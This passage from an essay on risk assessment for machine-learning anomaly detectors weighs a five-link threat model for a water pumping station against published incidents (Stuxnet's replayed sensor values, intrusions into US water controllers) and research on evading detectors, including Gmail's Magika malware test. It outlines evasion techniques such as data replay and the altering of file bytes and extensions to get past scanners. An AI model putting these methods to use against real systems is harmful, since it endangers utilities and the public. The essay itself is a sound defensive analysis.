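4. Make a change that real equipment or traffic could produce, that serves the attacker's aim, and that causes no alarm.
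5. Escape every other check, such as a second gauge, a worker on site or a customer who complains about low water pressure.

Most laboratory tests assume the first three, measure the fourth and leave out the fifth, so their results are conditional. The figure of 0.12 means that if an attacker has this access and knowledge and uses this method, the detector flags 12% of the anomalous moments. It doesn't mean that an attack on the plant has an 88% chance of success, and it doesn't measure how likely an attack is.

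A site can combine the links by multiplying, as long as each estimate assumes that the attacker has already passed the earlier ones. Suppose the owner of the pumping station makes these guesses:

| Link | Estimated chance |
|---|---|
| Someone gains control of the flow and pressure readings in a given year | 10% |
| The intruder keeps control long enough | 50% |
| The intruder knows enough to forge convincing readings | 40% |
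| The forged readings cause no alarm that operators act on | 90% |
| No other check reveals the burst in time | 30% |

The product is 0.54%, or about one chance in 185 per year. This estimate is not very reliable, because the owner has little data behind the first three guesses. Comparisons are more reliable because they don't depend on those guesses. A better detector that cut the fourth figure from 90% to 45% would halve the risk, and a second pressure gauge that cut the fifth from 30% to 3% would divide it by ten.

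Multiplying the estimates for each link gives the wrong answer if they ignore what the attacker has already done. Suppose half of all intruders are experts who always pass links 2, 3 and 4, and the other half fail all three. Each link stops half of the intruders, so multiplying suggests that 12.5% pass all three. The true figure is 50%, because any intruder who passes one of these links passes the other two.

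Recall is also not quite the right measure for the fourth link, because it is calculated over individual moments and the owner cares about whole attacks. A tester should therefore also report how many attacks ended without an alarm that anyone would have acted on.

### Weighing the chance of an attack against its cost

A conditional result is useful even when nobody expects its condition to be met. The water company can use it to decide which controller to protect first, and whether to trust the detector if it raises no alarm after a break-in.

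How much to spend on a more robust detector depends on the chance of an attack and its cost. In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025) compared an ordinary model with a robust one that resists attacks but makes more mistakes on ordinary data. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy and p the share of inputs that come from attackers. If every error costs the same, the robust model breaks even when it gives up A × p in accuracy. If A is 95% and p is 1%, it has to be at least 94.05% accurate. Training it also costs more. Raff and colleagues conclude that most companies don't need a robust model and should first look for protection outside the model.

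The assumption of equal costs matters a great deal. Raff and colleagues accept that a successful attack may cost far more than an ordinary mistake, and putting unequal costs into their formula changes the answer. Suppose only one input in a million comes from an attacker. If each successful attack costs 10,000 times as much as an ordinary error, the robust model can give up about 0.94 percentage points of accuracy and still break even. If it costs a million times as much, the robust model can give up about 47 points. A flooded plant might well cost that much more than an unnecessary inspection, so a site can't dismiss an attack just because it is rare. (The formula flatters the robust model a little, since it assumes that attackers always fool the ordinary model and can do nothing against the robust one.)

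### What real incidents show about access

The best-known case of forged readings is Stuxnet, the malware that attacked centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant and came to light in 2010. Ralph Langner's *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013) describes how one version recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor values and replayed them in a loop while it interfered with the process. So at least one well-funded attacker has gained and kept the access needed to forge readings, learned how the plant worked, and hidden the damage from its operators. Public accounts don't mention a learned anomaly detector at Natanz.

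More recent evidence comes from the FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), an advisory published with six other US agencies in April and updated in July. Since at least March 2026, intruders had disrupted controllers at water, energy and local government sites. They manipulated the data on operators' displays and changed the control logic. Some changes disabled alarms and automatic shutdowns, so equipment could become unsafe without any warning to the operators. At one site, the intruders added logic that overrode the instructions that kept the process within safe limits. The intruders had also copied the controllers' project files, from which they would have learned a good deal about how each process worked.

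ThreatRoundup's *CyberAv3ngers Built an 18-Month Toolkit to Rewire US Water PLCs* (2026) summarises an investigation by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. In 2023, the Iran-linked group CyberAv3ngers put slogans on operators' screens. Unit 42 found that the group had since moved on to rewriting control logic and faking the values operators see.

These reports are good evidence that intruders can get access and that some want to mislead operators. They don't mention a learned detector, so they aren't evidence that anyone evaded one. The advisory also doesn't specify whether the false values went only to the displays or would have reached a detector as well.

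The intruders in the advisory disabled programmed alarms instead of working out how to stay below a threshold. A site should therefore find out whether an intruder with access to a controller could also switch off a learned detector.

An attacker who only wants disruption would waste effort by evading an anomaly detector. In July 2026, intruders did not falsify readings but locked operators out of controllers at US water utilities and disconnected the devices from their networks, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Urges Water Utilities to Disconnect Exposed Systems*. Some utilities had to issue boil-water notices or run their equipment by hand. Mondaq's *Rising Cyberattacks On U.S. Water Infrastructure* (2026) also lists loss of pressure and flooding among the effects. TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026* (2026) reports that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency,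 saw attackers target more than 100 exposed water systems that month. The FBI had not publicly blamed any group for the July attacks, though two had claimed responsibility for those in Minnesota.

Intruders have also caused false alarms. In October 2025, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security warned that someone had manipulated a tank gauge at an oil and gas company, setting off alarms. The warning didn't mention a learned detector either.

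### The sceptical case

Some security researchers think the field has spent too much effort on attacks that nobody carries out. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that actual attackers use simple tactics against learned systems, and that companies have reasonably prioritized other threats. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no incident where an attacker had used gradients.

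Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues then asked a security company for data from its deep-learning phishing detector. In July 2022 alone, the detector was uncertain about about 9,000 phishing pages, which experts had to check by hand. Most were unlike anything in the training data. In a small sample of the rest, the researchers found tricks that attackers had known for decades. The pages went to the experts because the detector was uncertain about them, so a later paper, *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024), overstates the result when it describes all 9,000 as having evaded the detector.

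The same researchers make two further points about cost:

- A model is only one part of a larger system. Facebook's spam detector has four layers, each of which mixes learned and other methods. The upper layers block attacks that rely on large numbers of attempts, and the response is delayed, so an attacker learns little from it.
- The number of queries is a poor measure of effort. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the winning team used 320 queries but was the last to submit its solution. The third-placed team used 608 and was the first to submit. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing, not on an algorithm.

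Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues found 88 papers on attacks and defences at leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Only three gave a cost in money, and none measured human effort.

elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) reach a similar conclusion for network detectors in *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*. Outsiders can't see a network detector's output, which rules out attacks that depend on querying it. The most practical options left are to change traffic blindly, which gives inconsistent results, or to train a surrogate on similar data. They also found that regular retraining can make evasion less effective, even without altered examples in the training data, but it gives an attacker the chance to poison the model. In *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), they call white-box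 access to such a detector highly unrealistic but test with it as a worst case.

*Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, 2020) describes attacks on deployed systems with millions of users. The researchers had inside access and full knowledge of every component, but their attacks seldom worked on the first attempt. In many of the systems, an attacker could not directly edit the model's input and would have had to place a misleading object in front of a camera, for example. The researchers also judged unsophisticated attacks to be more likely than gradient-based ones and just as hard to defend against.

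### What practitioners report

*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 139 people who work with machine learning and found that evasion and poisoning happen in practice, but less often than ordinary security incidents.

A larger survey followed in 2023. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse and colleagues asked 271 practitioners what outsiders could reach:

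| Access for outsiders | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Model and inputs, enough for white-box evasion | 4.1% |
| Inputs but not necessarily the model, enough for black-box evasion | 34.6% |
| No queries at all | 36.5% |
| Fewer than 100 queries | about 16% |
| 100 to 1,000 queries | 4.8% |
| Unlimited queries | about 16% |

Grosse and colleagues compared query-based attacks, most of which needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, and point out that few respondents set their query limit in that range. Counting only those respondents understates how many systems the attacks could work on, because an attack that needs 100 queries also works where the limit is higher. About 29% of respondents allowed at least 100 queries.

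The 4.1% figure counts access that companies knowingly give to outsiders. If an intruder took over the link between a pump and SCADA, the company's engineer would still truthfully answer "none" in the survey, because the company gave nobody access. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that their figures cover only channels known to practitioners and that real threat levels may be higher. Their respondents also worked with AI of every kind, and only about one in seven was in cybersecurity. The survey is therefore a good reason to doubt attacks that need an open query interface, but it can't show how often intruders gain write access to industrial data.

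### How far the scepticism reaches

The easiest attacks on anomaly detectors, such as replaying or freezing the data, don't need gradients, though much of the debate is about them. An attacker with write access who prefers simple tactics would probably start with one of these attacks. The sceptics' argument is stronger against attacks that need detailed knowledge of the detector.

The lack of reported incidents is weaker evidence than it seems, because an attacker who evades a detector leaves no alarm to investigate. For *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, Siva Kumar and colleagues (2020) interviewed 28 organisations and found that most of their security engineers had no means of detecting attacks on learned systems. If victims discovered and reported one successful evasion in 20, there would be a 36% chance of no reports after 20 evasions and about a 5% chance after 58.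 Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues concede that some attackers may compute gradients without anyone being able to prove it.

The possibility of hidden attacks doesn't mean they are common. People notice an overflowing tank even if they never find out what caused it, so a lack of unexplained damage is fairly good evidence against frequent destructive attacks. It is much weaker evidence against data theft or attacks that slowly wear out a machine.

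The argument about how much effort attacks take has become the most dated. The 2023 poster for *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* quotes Konstantin Berlin, then head of AI at the security company Sophos, who argued that optimising an evasive input takes little effort and that the effort goes into engineering a tool that produces many varied attacks. AI models can now do a lot of that engineering. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, reported in November 2026 that the best public models complete about half of the software tasks that would take a skilled person 27 hours. Training a surrogate or adapting published attack code is this kind of work.

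METR measured software work in general, not attacks on detectors. Easier programming mainly affects the third and fourth links, and doesn't give anyone access to a plant's wiring or recordings of its sensors. Defenders can also use the same models to test their own detectors more thoroughly. Still, a threat model from 2022 that excluded surrogate attacks because they took too much skilled labour needs to be reviewed.

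### A test against Gmail

Researchers can rarely test an attack on a complete system in use. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) did so on Gmail's malware scanning, with Google's permission, in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*. They attacked a classifier rather than an anomaly detector, but the test shows how much a result for one component can differ from a result for the whole system.

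Gmail scans attachments in stages, starting with a quick check for signs of known malware. Then a neural network called Magika, alongside older tools, identifies the file type from 1,536 bytes of the file, and Gmail passes the file to a scanner that specialises in that type. If Magika mistakes a malicious PDF for something else, the PDF may go to a scanner that isn't designed to detect it. Google had published Magika with the same parameters that Gmail used, so the researchers had white-box knowledge of the model.

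Researchers attacked Magika by altering only bytes that don't affect how a file works, such as those in comments. Across seven common file types, altering 13 bytes was enough to fool it 90% of the time. With no limit on the number of altered bytes, the attack always succeeded.

Getting a file through all of Gmail took more work:

- They started with a malicious PDF that popular antivirus programs didn't recognise, to get past the check for known malware.
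- They removed the ".pdf" ending from its name, because Gmail appeared to send any file with that ending straight to the PDF scanner.
- They altered the file to fool the older file-type tools as well as Magika.

Gmail then delivered the file to a second account that the researchers controlled. The file opened normally on Ubuntu Linux, but on some other systems the recipient might have had to restore the file extension first.

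The 90% figure therefore applies to one component. Against the whole system, Nasr and colleagues got one file delivered, which proves that the system could be evaded but can't give a success rate. The abstract reports both results in one sentence, so a hasty reader could conclude that 90% of malware altered this way would get through Gmail.

The test also led Nasr and colleagues to develop a stronger defence, which Google has put into use. Retraining Magika and keeping the new parameters secret was only a partial defence. An attacker with one surrogate model succeeded 35% of the time with 10 altered bytes, and more surrogates raised the success rate. Against the stronger defence, even an attacker with large resources succeeded only 20% of the time with 50 altered bytes. Nasr and colleagues present the original weakness as a case where a real attacker would have had good reason to compute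 gradients, though they don't report that anyone did.

### Two deployments compared

The same laboratory result can matter a great deal at one site and very little at another. In one hypothetical deployment, a remote pumping station sends all three of its sensor readings over one link to a detector at head office. In another, a detector on an office network checks for unusual traffic leaving the company.

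| Link | Remote pumping station | Office network |
|---|---|---|
| Getting access | Taking over one link gives control of every reading | Malware on one computer controls only that computer's packets |
| Keeping it | Nobody visits for a month at a time | Staff isolate infected computers, often within days |
| Knowing enough | A day of old readings is enough for a replay | The attacker can't see alarms and has to guess the features |
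| Making the change | Any normal-looking value will do | The stolen data must still reach the attacker |
| Escaping other checks | None before the next visit | Monitoring on each computer, plus rules for known attacks |

Results for an attacker who controls every channel apply almost directly to the pumping station. An intruder who takes over the link faces few further obstacles, so the chance of unnoticed damage is close to the chance of a takeover. The owner can still use the detector to find leaks and faulty sensors. But if there are signs of an intrusion on that link, a lack of alarms should not reassure anyone, and someone should drive out and read a gauge. A second pressure sensor with its own connection would reduce the risk more than a better model would.

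On the office network, a white-box attack that edits a table of traffic features is a poor guide to what an intruder could do. The company would learn more by sending real attack traffic through the detector, first unaltered and then with delays and padding that an intruder could add without any feedback. If the detector misses most of the unaltered attacks, as both of Zaro's anomaly detectors did, the second test is almost irrelevant. The company should then worry about the detector's recall on unaltered attacks before evasion, and rely more on its other checks.

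Either assessment can become outdated. If the pumping station gets a float switch that stops the pump without going through the PLC, an intruder on the link can no longer cause a flood just by forging readings. If the supplier of the office detector publishes the model, as Google did with Magika, an attacker no longer has to guess the features and can test the attack in private. The owner should go through the five links again after any such change, even if the detector itself hasn't changed.
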